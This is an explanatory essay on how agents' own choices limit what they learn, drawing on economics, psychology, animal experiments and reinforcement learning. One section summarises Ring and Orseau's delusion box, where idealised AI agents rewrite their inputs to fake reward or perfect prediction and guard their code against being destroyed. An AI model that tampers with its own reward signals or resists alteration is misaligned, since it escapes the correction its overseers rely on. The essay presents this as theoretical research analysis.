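Economists study the same situation in games. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a state of play in which all players do what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. Their beliefs about what would follow a different move can be false, and they don't find out because nobody makes that move.

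This can happen to a single person too. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. She learns only whether she won. If she keeps betting on green, she wins 39% of the time, more than the one in three she would expect if the colours were equally common. She may well conclude that green is the most common colour, although betting on black would win half the time.

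Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, argue that a false belief can last if it makes a good policy look bad, because nobody tries the policy, whereas a belief that makes a bad policy look good is refuted once somebody tries it. In their example, a government keeps inflation high because it believes that lowering it would cause high unemployment. In the model, unemployment would stay low even if inflation fell, but the government sees only high inflation and low unemployment, as it expected.

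In a model by Battigalli and colleagues, unlimited data under one fixed policy would leave such a government unable to determine only one number, the direct effect of the policy on unemployment. The room's data also left one number undetermined, *k*.

An agent that cares about the future can escape a false model, because it has a reason to try new things now. Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent choosing between a familiar policy with a payoff of 0 and a new one with a payoff of either +1 or −1. The new policy was better on average, but the agent began by believing that it was worse. When the agent valued each period half as much as the one before, it never tried the new policy. When it valued each period 90% as much, the outcome depended on its initial pessimism. With an expected payoff of −0.2 and a true average of 0.2, it used the new policy about half of the time, with later periods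 given less weight. With an expected payoff of −0.5 and a true average of 0.5, it had more to gain, but its greater pessimism kept it from ever trying the policy, so it learned nothing.

### Acting in order to learn

The remedy is to choose some actions partly for the information they bring. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for this in 1960. A dual controller takes account of how an action will affect both the world and what the agent will know about it.

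*Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) gives a simple form of the idea for an agent that wants to bring an output as close as possible to an ideal value it doesn't know. The expected squared distance has two parts:

expected cost = E[ (output − best guess of the ideal)² ] + E[ (error of that guess)² ]

Both terms concern the next step, after the agent has acted and observed the result. Suppose aiming straight at its current guess gives a first term of 0 and a second of 4, while aiming one unit to the side lets it learn something and gives terms of 1 and 2. The second option has the lower total, 3 instead of 4, so the agent explores. It needs no curiosity bonus, just as the agent that opened a cupboard to look for food needed none.

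Calculating the best dual controller is intractable in general, so engineers use approximations. The simplest is to add a small random signal to the action. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that for most systems, more variation improves the estimates but worsens the control. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) illustrates this with a robot that strayed further from its intended path when the researchers disturbed it more strongly.

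If the agent in the room adds a random signal with variance *V* to −1.8 × state, the temperature's variance rises from 1 to 1 + 0.25*V*. After *n* hours, the standard error of its estimate of the heater's power is 1/√(*nV*). With *V* = 0.4, the temperature's variance is 10% higher, and after 100 hours the standard error is 0.16, enough to tell 0.5 from 1.0 fairly reliably. With *V* = 0.04, the variance is only 1% higher, but the agent needs 1,000 hours to reach the same standard error. Either way, the signal adds 10 units of squared error in total. Halving the standard error would quadruple that total.

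An agent that aims only for steadiness gains nothing in return for these 10 units unless its circumstances change. The agent that is also penalized for its actions does gain from experimenting. It would lose about 64 units in an equally precise experiment, because the random heating is penalized too, but finding the best rule would then save it 0.26 units an hour. It would recover the loss after about 250 hours. If it will leave the room sooner than that, it does better not to run the experiment.

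Control can also help an agent that keeps experimenting learn more, because it allows larger experiments within the same limit on variance. Suppose the temperature's variance must not exceed 5.26, its natural level without any heating. An agent that leaves the room alone is already at the limit, so it can't add any random heating. An agent that first cancels the carry-over reduces the variance to 1 and can then add random heating with a variance of 17. As a rule of thumb, Gustavsson and colleagues recommend reducing the variance as far as possible by control, then adding variation up to the limit. They admit that the best controller requires the knowledge one is trying to gain, though a rough one is a start.

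### How much exploration is enough?

Sellers face a version of this problem because they must find the best price while losing money on every wrong one. den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using CVP*, show that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best may never discover the best price. They propose forbidding prices within an interval that slowly shrinks, so that prices keep varying but by less and less.

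Keskin and Zeevi (2014) calculated the smallest loss a seller can achieve compared with someone who knows the demand from the start. Over *T* periods, this loss grows like √*T* if the seller begins with no knowledge of demand, but only like log *T* if she already knows the average demand at one price. Over 10,000 periods, √*T* is 100 and log *T* is about 9, so knowing the average demand at one price can greatly reduce how much she needs to experiment.

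*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit rule for when an agent should explore. The agent knows how the system behaves by itself but not what its own action does, which it can learn only by acting. It may not even know in which direction the action pushes the system. The controller acts on its best estimate when the data are good enough and adds a random component when they aren't. An earlier paper, *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025), derived a similar rule for another class of systems.

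In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring wasn't yet worthwhile. Then it randomised its action for a single step and quickly learned what it needed. One random action is far less exploration than the sellers need, but the controller also has a looser standard to meet. Rantzer guarantees that the total cost in this example will be at most 100 times the total squared disturbances, whereas the sellers are judged against somebody who knows everything.

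Forgetting old data can replace deliberate exploration. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a learner avoids the trap if it estimates θ from a suitably chosen window of recent data. Suppose the doctor is stuck near an action of 0.1 and estimates θ from only her last ten patients. The standard error of her estimate is then about 9.5, so it soon moves away from 1 and she starts changing doses again, though some of her estimates will be far off.

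### When the world supplies the variation

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to experiment, because its actions already vary enough. Something has to move the action independently of the state, though, and the agent has to know how the action actually moved. Random changes in the room's temperature weren't enough, because the action moved with the temperature in a fixed ratio, so the agent learned nothing about the two coefficients. An unsteady heater helps only if the agent measures the heater's actual output, not just the heat it asked for.

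A changing goal also works. If the household wants 21 °C by day and 18 °C at night, the same temperature calls for different amounts of heating at different times, which separates the effect of the heater from the carry-over. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Finite Inventories*, a seller has a limited stock that perishes at the end of each season. The task itself makes the prices vary, so the seller learns about demand just by charging prices close to the best ones.

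Slow or complicated reactions can have the same effect. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves for a common class of linear systems that no added signal is necessary if the controller responds with enough delay, or to enough past values, relative to the system's complexity. For example, an agent that reacts partly to the temperature an hour ago does not act in a fixed ratio to the present temperature. If the controller meets neither condition, a sufficiently varied added signal solves the problem.

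Changes in the world are a less dependable means of escape. Keskin and Zeevi repeated their simulation with θ rising slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and then falling back, and about 20% of the runs still got stuck at 1. A learner whose action is close to zero can't detect that θ is changing. It escapes if θ keeps moving away from the uninformative value fast enough, because even a tiny action eventually produces a visible response.

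Natural variation can also support a false belief. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that both grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves all its money to the other. The data therefore suggest that a country without monopolies gets no investment. If both refused at once, the investor would stay in both, and the combined benefit to each country and the investor would be higher. But the two countries never refuse in the same year, so they never see this outcome.

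## Do animals, people and machines learn less from experience they choose?

The doctor who settled near the standard dose learned little because her own choices produced her data. Researchers can test how common this is by pairing two learners, letting only one act, and giving both the same inputs. In the best-known experiments of this kind, the learner who only watched did worse.

Such experiments can't show whether an agent's choices gave it poor data, because both learners get the same data. Testing that requires comparing the agent with a learner whose data came from somewhere else. Researchers have made both comparisons, with different results.

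### Kittens on a carousel

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) studied ten pairs of kittens. They kept most of the kittens in the dark except for about three hours a day on a small carousel. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness, while the other rode in a basket that copied its partner's movements, so both saw much the same things.

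The researchers then placed each kitten on a ledge with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep drop, covered with glass, on the other. The walkers stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders went to either side about equally often. Held and Hein concluded that an animal learns to guide itself by sight only if it sees how its own movements change the view. The riders passed the test after two days of running free in a lit room.

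In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues let a kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so general timidity can't explain the failure.

Boredom might explain why the kittens that rode in the 1963 experiment didn't learn to avoid the deep side of the visual cliff. In 1988, Walk and colleagues gave kittens that couldn't walk around something to pay attention to, such as toy cars racing on a track, and these kittens did learn to avoid the deep side. Perhaps the 1963 riders had stopped looking, and walking helped the other kittens mainly by keeping them alert.

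In Held's experiments with adults, people wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around adapted to the shift, but those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. Held and Mikaelian (1964) then let people drive the wheelchair themselves. They still didn't adapt, even though they had chosen where to go, so choice alone wasn't enough. Other laboratories found adaptation in people who hadn't moved at all, and by the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps but isn't necessary.

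### People who pick their own examples

Choosing can also produce better data. Suppose a boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and a learner finds out from each example which side of the boundary it falls on. If she always picks the middle of the remaining range, seven examples narrow it to less than 1 unit. Seven random examples leave a range of 22 units on average, and she would need 254 random examples to match the seven she chose.

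Someone who watched her and reasoned perfectly would narrow the range just as far, because the examples contain the same information whoever picked them, but real observers don't narrow it as far. In *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) taught people to sort circles into two categories. The circles differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn through them. Some people designed the circles they wanted to learn about, others saw exactly the circles somebody else had designed, and a third group saw circles the experimenters had generated. When the category depended on one feature, such as size, the people who designed their own circles learned best.

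Markant and Gureckis attribute this to the different hypotheses people have in mind. Someone who suspects that size matters tries circles near the size where she thinks the categories meet. An observer who suspects that the angle matters sees the same circles, but they don't test her hypothesis.

The advantage of choosing examples disappeared when the category depended on a combination of size and angle. This is probably because people tend to test simple rules, and a person who tests only one feature at a time can choose many examples without discovering a rule that combines two.

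### A network in the passenger seat

Machines allow a stricter version of the kitten experiment, because researchers can make the inputs exactly the same. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on 57 Atari games. Each network estimated how many points every available action would eventually bring. Only one network in each pair played during training, and both learned from its games, in the same order. The two networks differed only in their random starting values. In tests, the network that hadn't played generally did much worse.

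An invented example shows how this can happen. Running is worth 10 points and jumping 5. By chance, the network that plays starts with a low estimate for jumping, and the second network starts with an estimate of 12. The first network nearly always runs, so the shared data contain too few jumps to correct the second network's estimate, and it jumps when its turn comes. If the second network had been playing all along, it would have jumped early, scored 5, and lowered its estimate.

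The results fit this explanation. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave similar values to the actions that the player usually took, but they ranked different actions highest in more than three quarters of situations. The partner learned more when the player made more random moves. Extra training on the same data made the partner worse.

Ostrovski and colleagues also began with two copies of a network that already played well. They stopped training one copy but let it keep playing, and trained the other on its games. In all but the easiest games, the second copy quickly lost its skill, even though it had started out identical to the player that produced its data. Its estimates drifted for moves that rarely appeared in the data but remained good for the rest.

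The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of a network's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

Later work has both supported and limited this result. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that agents which pool their experience can each do worse than an agent that learns alone, which they attributed to the small share of the pooled data that each agent had generated itself. But Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, trained agents only to imitate an expert that ran experiments before pursuing a goal. The agents could then run experiments themselves and use causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Large language models also learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, although developers now usually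 train them further on the models' own attempts. The 2021 failure therefore applies to a particular kind of learner with a narrow set of data, and doesn't show that passive learning must fail.

### Errors that choice protects

An agent that always takes the action it thinks best finds out when it has overestimated an action, but not when it has underestimated one and so never tries it. The government that never tried lowering inflation, for example, could not find out that doing so would work better than it expected.

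In simulations reported in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001), learners who repeated what had worked became biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even when those options were as good as the alternatives or better. Denrell and March call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. The bias was weaker in learners who adjusted their estimates slowly.

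Suppose each meal at a restaurant is equally likely to be better or worse than eating at home, and customers go back as long as they have had at least as many good meals there as bad ones. Half of them have a bad first meal and never return. Another eighth give up after the third meal. Eventually every customer stops going, having had one more bad meal than good, and believes the restaurant is worse than eating at home. Even if 60% of the meals are good, two thirds of customers eventually give up on the restaurant, although it is better than eating at home.

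Suppose the woman's employer takes her to the restaurant every Friday, whether or not she wants to go. After a year, she has a fairly accurate opinion of the food. In this case, choice does make people learn less. The comparison used with the kittens and the networks couldn't have revealed this, because a partner who saw only the meals a customer chose would know as little about the food as the customer did.

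Someone who avoids one restaurant can still learn about it by generalising from similar ones. But in *The Limits of Learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that generalising can itself create what they call a learning trap, a stable false belief that survives plenty of experience. People played beekeepers who decided which bees to approach. They earned points for approaching a friendly bee and lost more for approaching a dangerous one. The bees differed in several features and were dangerous only if two particular features occurred together.

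Many people concluded that one of those features was enough to make a bee dangerous. If each feature is present in half of the bees, independently of the other, someone with this belief avoids twice as many bees as she needs to. She never meets a dangerous one, so her rule appears to work perfectly. People who found out whether each bee was dangerous, including the bees they had avoided, made this mistake much less often. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes that they expected to help people who learned only from the bees they approached, but the mistake persisted.

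The beekeeper's false rule and the true one make the same predictions about everything she sees, as the models of the room did about temperature. Like the doctor, she would do better if she knew the true rule.

### Feeling one's own touch less

People also perceive some effects of their actions less strongly than when someone or something else causes them, which psychologists call sensory attenuation. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger and told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn.

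The researchers then replaced one partner with a machine that pressed on a person's finger, and asked the person to reproduce the force. People who pressed with a finger of the other hand pressed too hard, which suggests that their own touch felt weaker to them. When they controlled the machine with a joystick instead, the force was about right. Both presses were voluntary, so how the action is connected to the body seems to matter, as it did for the people who drove their own wheelchairs.

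The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the touch it is about to cause and subtracts part of it. This need not reduce what a person knows about the world. The agent in the heated room recovered its knowledge of the weather by subtracting its own effects, and the same kind of subtraction can make a touch from someone else stand out.

Active inference explains the effect differently, and its explanation does imply a loss. On this theory, a person moves her hand by predicting that it has already moved, while her senses indicate that it hasn't. Brown, Adams and colleagues argue in *Active Inference, Sensory Attenuation and Illusions* (2013) that she can move only if she temporarily gives less weight to this sensory evidence. Otherwise the evidence would correct the prediction before her muscles could fulfil it.

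Suppose a person predicts that her hand is 10 cm to the right of where it is. If her senses get nine times as much weight as the prediction, her estimate is 1 cm to the right, and her reflexes barely move her hand. If the weights are reversed, her estimate is 9 cm to the right, and her hand moves most of the way.

If this is right, an agent must sense its own body less well while it moves. The theory predicts that it will also miss touches it didn't cause, because the agent gives less weight to sensory evidence whatever its source. People do detect light touches less well on a moving arm, though researchers dispute whether this is the same effect. The objection from Yon and colleagues also applies, because people notice when something knocks a moving hand off course.

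Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that couldn't reduce the weight it gave to its senses. To move at all, it had to be overconfident in its predictions. It then matched forces accurately but wrongly attributed part of the force it had produced to an outside cause. They offer this as a model of schizophrenia, since patients tend to match forces unusually well and some believe that others control their movements.

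Sensory attenuation is weak evidence that acting makes agents learn less about the world, because it affects only the moving part of the body and ends when the movement does. For example, it would have done little to reduce what the walking kittens learned through their eyes.

### What a simulated bacterium needs to know

Unlike these experiments, *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) always lets the learner choose its actions and varies the goal that guides its choices. The learner is a simplified bacterium looking for a source of food. At each step, it senses only whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. It can run straight ahead or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. It has to learn how likely each action is to leave it facing up the gradient.

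The researchers compared agents that chose their actions at random, to gain information, to find food, or to do both. They trained 300 models of each kind and measured how far each model was from one that had unlimited data about every action. They also measured how well agents predicted the results of their own actions, and whether the finished models could guide an agent to the food. In that last test, every agent sought both food and information and had stopped learning, so only the models differed.

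| The agent chose actions | Accuracy of the whole model | Error about its own actions | Models that failed to guide it to food |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Highest (tied) | Second highest | None |
| For information | Highest (tied) | Highest | None |
| For food | Lowest | Lowest | 36% |
| For both | In between | Second lowest | None |

The agent that sought only food had the least accurate model but made the best predictions about its own actions. Ranking the agents by how often their predictions came true would almost reverse their ranking by model accuracy.

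More than a third of the food-seekers' models were still useless after 4,000 steps, and training for 10,000 steps made no difference. Tschantz and colleagues call this a bad bootstrap. The failed model they examined predicted that when the agent faced the food, tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing that way. The agent therefore kept tumbling and never learned what running does. This is the hot stove effect, except that the agent avoided running because of a poor starting guess rather than a bad experience.

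The researchers then gave a failed model to an agent that also valued information. It tumbled for 900 steps, until it had so little left to learn from tumbling that running looked more worthwhile. After a few runs it discovered that running works, so it kept running and never needed to finish learning about tumbling.

The agent that sought both food and information learned to reach the food in fewer steps than any of the others, though its model was less accurate than the random agent's. It had learned more than the others about running towards food, and less than the random and information-seeking agents about everything else. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that such models work *because* they misdescribe the world. Their results support the weaker claim that the agent saved time by not studying what it didn't need. Nothing suggests that a complete model would have guided it any worse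 if it had taken no extra time to learn.

### Does doing the task well cost knowledge?

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, built an agent whose world model is a human-readable graph. They put it in a 3-by-3 grid with food in one corner. The agent could sense only the strength of the food's smell, which was the same in several squares, so it had to infer its position from its past actions. Some agents sought the food from the start. Others first explored, choosing actions for the information they expected to gain, and only then sought the food.

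The food-seekers learned faster. They could predict 65 inputs in a row, on average, after 17,500 rounds of training, while the wanderers needed 28,000. But an agent can also predict well by choosing actions whose results it already knows. To find out how much of this success was due to the models themselves, Pazem and colleagues made all the agents act at random. The middle half of the wanderers then predicted between 36 and 40 inputs in a row, and the middle half of the food-seekers between 25 and 39.

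When the agents could track several possible locations at once, every wanderer whose model had settled reached 76 inputs, while the middle half of the food-seekers reached between 47 and 73.

So the food-seekers' success had partly hidden the gaps in their models. The typical difference was small, though, and food-seekers with good models could go straight to the opposite corner when the researchers changed the goal. In a simpler task, agents had to press a lever at the right moment. This task had only four states, so there was little to overlook, and most agents ended up with the same model however they had trained.

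The way a goal is described to an agent can matter as much as whether it has one. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a grid of the same size from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, which is possible by six routes. Some agents had only the final square as their goal, while others also had a preferred square for every step along one route. There were ten agents of each kind, and each goal could be strict, with nearly all the preference on one square, or more relaxed.

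In this experiment, the agents that performed better learned less. All ten agents with strict goals for every step reached the corner in every round from the eighth onwards, using the same route each time. Agents with only the final goal failed more often, and their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth of 200 rounds, but they eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues report that these agents also learned more about where each action leads from each square.

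Every agent's score included a bonus for learning what its actions do, so a lack of curiosity doesn't explain the difference. The goal part of the score was much larger than the bonus, and in agents with only a final goal it also gave better scores to predictions that were spread out. Suppose such an agent gives the goal a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. For each step, the goal part of the score is the divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred probabilities for its location. If the agent is certain it will be on a wrong square, the divergence is 4.61 nats. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the divergence is only 1.91 nats.

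A familiar route to the goal crosses three wrong squares first, so it scores 13.90 nats over four steps. A completely unfamiliar sequence of moves scores 7.62. Lower is better, so the agent is drawn to the unfamiliar sequence, often fails to reach the goal, and learns where those moves lead. If it has a preferred square for every step, the familiar route matches them all and scores 0.33, and nothing unfamiliar can compete. (The probabilities are invented, and the full score has other terms that partly offset the effect.)

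Torresan and colleagues suggest the agents that had explored more might cope better if something blocked a route. They didn't test this, so the extra knowledge had no measured benefit.

### What the learner is after

In these studies, a learner's goal when it chooses seems to matter more than whether it chooses. The people who designed their own circles and the beekeepers both controlled what they saw. The circle designers only had to learn the categories, and there was no penalty for a badly chosen circle. The beekeepers lost points for every dangerous bee they approached, which gave them a reason to stop looking.

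The best evidence for this pattern comes from the simulated bacterium, where the researchers changed the aim and kept everything else the same. The other two simulations show the same pattern, but all three worlds were tiny. The evidence from people is more indirect, because the circle-sorting and bee-approaching tasks differ in many ways besides the aim. A better test would use the same bees for everyone, but pay some people for the points they earn and others for how well they describe the dangerous bees afterwards, to see whether the second group avoids the trap.

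An agent can learn an accurate model without seeking information. A simulated bacterium that acted at random learned as accurate a model as one that sought information. This was possible because the bacteria had only two actions and two kinds of input. In a larger simulated world, Tschantz and colleagues found that the agent that sought information learned a considerably more accurate model than the random one.

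The Atari networks fit the pattern least well. Like the beekeepers, the network that played pursued points, yet it learned to play far better than its partner. Its occasional random moves gave it some protection against underestimates, and pursuing points corrected its overestimates. But Ostrovski and colleagues measured how well the networks played, and a network can play well without knowing much about the parts of a game it never visits.

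## What is left to learn when a system only has to predict itself?

The beekeepers and the simulated bacteria chose what they would see next, but what they saw still came from the world. An agent with more control could write its own inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device that allows this, called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it. At first it passes every input through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to alter the inputs or replace them all with zeros.

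An agent that sees only what its own program produces has only itself to predict. Whether it would put itself in that position depends on what it is trying to maximise.

### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau discuss ideal agents that no real computer could run. Such an agent begins with every computer program that might be producing its inputs, and treats each program as a possible world. It gives each world a weight, typically higher for shorter programs, and discards any world that contradicts what it has seen. None of these worlds contains any randomness. The four agents differ in what they maximise and how far ahead they look:

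| Agent | What it maximises | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward over a fixed number of coming steps, where the reward is part of the input | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, as early as possible, where only inputs determine whether it has reached the goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions over a fixed number of coming steps | Yes |
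| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the possible worlds that its inputs will have ruled out by some distant time | No |

To see why the prediction-seeking agent uses the box, suppose its inputs are ones and zeros. It predicts the digit with more weight behind it, so each time it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. If the true world started with a weight of 1/2^1000, the agent can make at most 1,000 errors before it has learned everything that affects its inputs.

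Many possible worlds contain a delusion box, so together they have more weight than the true world alone. Suppose their combined weight is 1/2^20. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent then needs only about 20 errors to become convinced that it has a box. It could still have 980 errors ahead of it while it learned about the rest of the world. If it programs the box to show only zeros, it will make none of them. (The weights are invented.)

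So the agent stops learning when it still knows very little about its world. The box is most attractive to agents with the most left to learn. The world has no randomness, so an agent that already knew it completely could predict it perfectly and would gain nothing from the box.

The argument is weakest where the agent discovers the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to think a box is as likely as the argument requires. But an agent that wants to avoid errors may not explore that much, just as the surprise-avoiding agent in the haunted house didn't. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that their reasoning is informal, and mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs.

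The reinforcement-learning agent makes a simpler calculation. Let *P* be the probability that it has a box, and *r* the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It expects at least *P* if it uses the box to set its reward to 1, and at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*) if it doesn't. It therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds if *r* is 0.5. This agent needs to fake only the reward, so it can let the rest of its input through and keep learning, whereas the prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it would otherwise fail to predict.

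The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimize the remaining weight. If it writes its own inputs, every world with a box would give it those same inputs, so it can't rule out any of them, and the remaining weight never falls below 1/2^20. If it leaves the box alone, its inputs can bring the weight down towards 1/2^1000. It might use the box occasionally, but it would do worse by using it all the time. Strictly, the argument covers only an agent that can already foresee the results of its actions, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave the same way eventually.

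In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an agent can fake a reward but can't give itself new knowledge by writing its own inputs, because it already knows what it is going to write. This is true of ideal agents, but an agent with limited computing power could have the box display the digits of a number it had never calculated, and it would fail to predict them. It would learn some arithmetic this way, but nothing about the outside world.

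### Static on the television

Orseau also conceded that in a world with randomness, television static could hold the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent's attention forever, as it would with any agent that seeks surprise. Orseau thought one could reasonably call this self-delusion too.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixes the fault by having the agent maximise information gain instead, which static doesn't provide. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two aims coincide if none of the possible worlds is random, so the fault had not mattered in the original setting.

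Orseau and colleagues prove that the new agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which the government that never lowered inflation failed to do. The agent also avoids traps it could never escape. Avoiding them isn't trivial, as Orseau explains in an interview. An agent that aimed to end up able to predict every possible future could jump into a pit where it would see the same thing whatever it did, and its predictions would be perfect from then on. An agent that values information gain has no reason to jump, because it would learn nothing in the pit.

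### An agent with something to lose

So far nothing could happen to the agent while it was using the box. Ring and Orseau next let the world read and change the agent's code, so the world can destroy the agent.

In a simplified case, a prediction-seeking agent either stays intact or turns into a simpleton that doesn't use the box to alter its inputs. The simpleton faces the complicated outside world and makes many prediction errors, so the agent has a reason to protect itself from becoming one. But the agent can't see threats while the box hides the world, and if it looks out, it will make prediction errors.

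Suppose the agent scores a point for each correct prediction over the next 1,000 steps and nothing once it has been destroyed. If it looks out on every tenth step, it avoids all danger but gets half of those predictions wrong, so it scores 950. If it never looks and has a 0.2% chance of destruction at each step, it can expect only about 430 points, so it should look. If the chance is 0.005%, it can expect about 975 points and should stay blind. Danger therefore restores some incentive to learn, but only about threats, and only if they are serious enough. (These numbers are invented too.)

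Danger can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, in a world that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough bad experiences, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless. The knowledge-seeking agent must also be careful, because it can't keep learning after the world has altered it. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, so it keeps investigating the outside world.

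### Shutting the world out or mirroring it

The delusion box is easy to confuse with perfect control, because both can give an agent an input that never changes. For example, two agents could each perfectly predict a thermometer that always reads 20 °C. One has a delusion box on its thermometer and leaves its heater off, while the other has a heater that exactly cancels the effect of every change in the weather.

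Suppose each agent must also predict its own heating a day ahead. The agent with the box already knows that it won't use the heater. The other agent's heating mirrors the weather, as a good controller's actions do. If the weather's push on the room has a variance of 100, an agent that always predicts its average heating will typically be off by 10 degrees' worth of heat. If it notices that each day's weather has a correlation of 0.9 with the next day's, its typical error falls to 4.4 degrees. To predict its own heating any better, it has to learn more about what causes the weather.

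Only an agent that shuts out the world has nothing outside itself left to learn. An agent with perfect control still has much to learn, but it has an incentive to learn it only if its score includes its actions or it needs the forecast for something else. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent is scored only on its inputs, so it would do as well with perfect control as with the delusion box.

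### Networks that predict their own codes

Training a neural network can accidentally create something like a delusion box. A network usually converts an input, such as an image, into a shorter list of numbers called a representation, which it uses for later computation. In self-predictive learning, engineers train the network to predict its own next representation instead of the next input. The network then doesn't have to predict irrelevant detail, but it also produces what it is trained to predict.

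Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, staying where it is 90% of the time, and its network represents one room as +1 and the other as −1. The best prediction for the next step is 0.8 times the current number, with an average squared error of 0.36. If the network halves its numbers to +0.5 and −0.5, the error falls to 0.09, although it predicts the robot's movements no better than before. If it represents both rooms as 0, the error is zero, but the representation no longer shows where the robot is. Engineers call this representation collapse. It resembles closing the window, except that it steadies the network's internal representation rather than its sensory input.

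*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains how two features of training keep many working systems from collapsing. When training adjusts the representation, it treats the next representation as a fixed target, so it ignores any improvement that would come from making the target easier to predict. Training also finds the best predictor for the current representation before each adjustment. That predictor has already made any change of scale that would help it match the fixed target, so shrinking the numbers in the representation brings no benefit.

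Tang and colleagues prove that with both safeguards and infinitely small adjustments, parts of a representation that start out different can't become identical. They also trained two-part representations in 100 randomly generated worlds. When they removed either safeguard, the two parts began to converge. Even with both in place, representations partly collapsed when the adjustments were a realistic size.

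Many systems use a related safeguard. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the network predicts the representations of a second network, which is a slowly updated average of the first network's past versions. The first network can then do little to make its immediate target easier to predict.

Once collapse is impossible, a network can learn about the world through self-prediction. Tang and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which, among other conditions, a move between any two states is as likely in one direction as in the other. In that case, training never reduces a measure of how much the representation captures about how the world changes. Suppose a light in the robot's rooms also flickers at random. A two-part representation scores highest on this measure if it distinguishes the rooms and ignores the light, because the light's current state doesn't help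 predict its later state. Training can get stuck before it reaches the best representation, and it made hardly any progress in a three-state world where moves were much more likely in one direction than the other.

This network differs from the agent in the box because its inputs still come from the world. It only has to predict itself, but what it predicts depends on where the robot goes.

### Networks that make themselves simpler

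What happens if training may change both the prediction and its target? Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, allowed exactly this. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs, or judge whether a film review was positive. Each network also had to predict the activity of some of its own internal units. Training minimised

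loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × average of (predicted activity − actual activity)²

where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the two tasks. A network can lower the second term by learning how it works or by becoming easier to predict.

In all three tasks, networks that also had to predict themselves were simpler than networks that did not. The connection strengths in their final layer were less spread out, and an estimate of how many parameters they effectively used was lower. That estimate fell further as the researchers gave self-prediction more weight. They trained each version ten times.

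Accuracy mostly stayed about the same and rose slightly for the film reviews. But the two smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits properly when Premakumar and colleagues gave self-prediction a very high weight. Much like a fixed prior, the classification task stops the network from making itself as predictable as possible, provided the task carries enough weight.

The experiment doesn't show what information the simpler networks had lost. A network that only has to name a digit can discard the digit's slant without becoming less accurate, so accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss. Testing the trained networks for features the task didn't require would show whether self-prediction had made them lose information. Premakumar and colleagues were more interested in a possible benefit, that a network which can easily predict itself may also be easier for others to predict and cooperate with.

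### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

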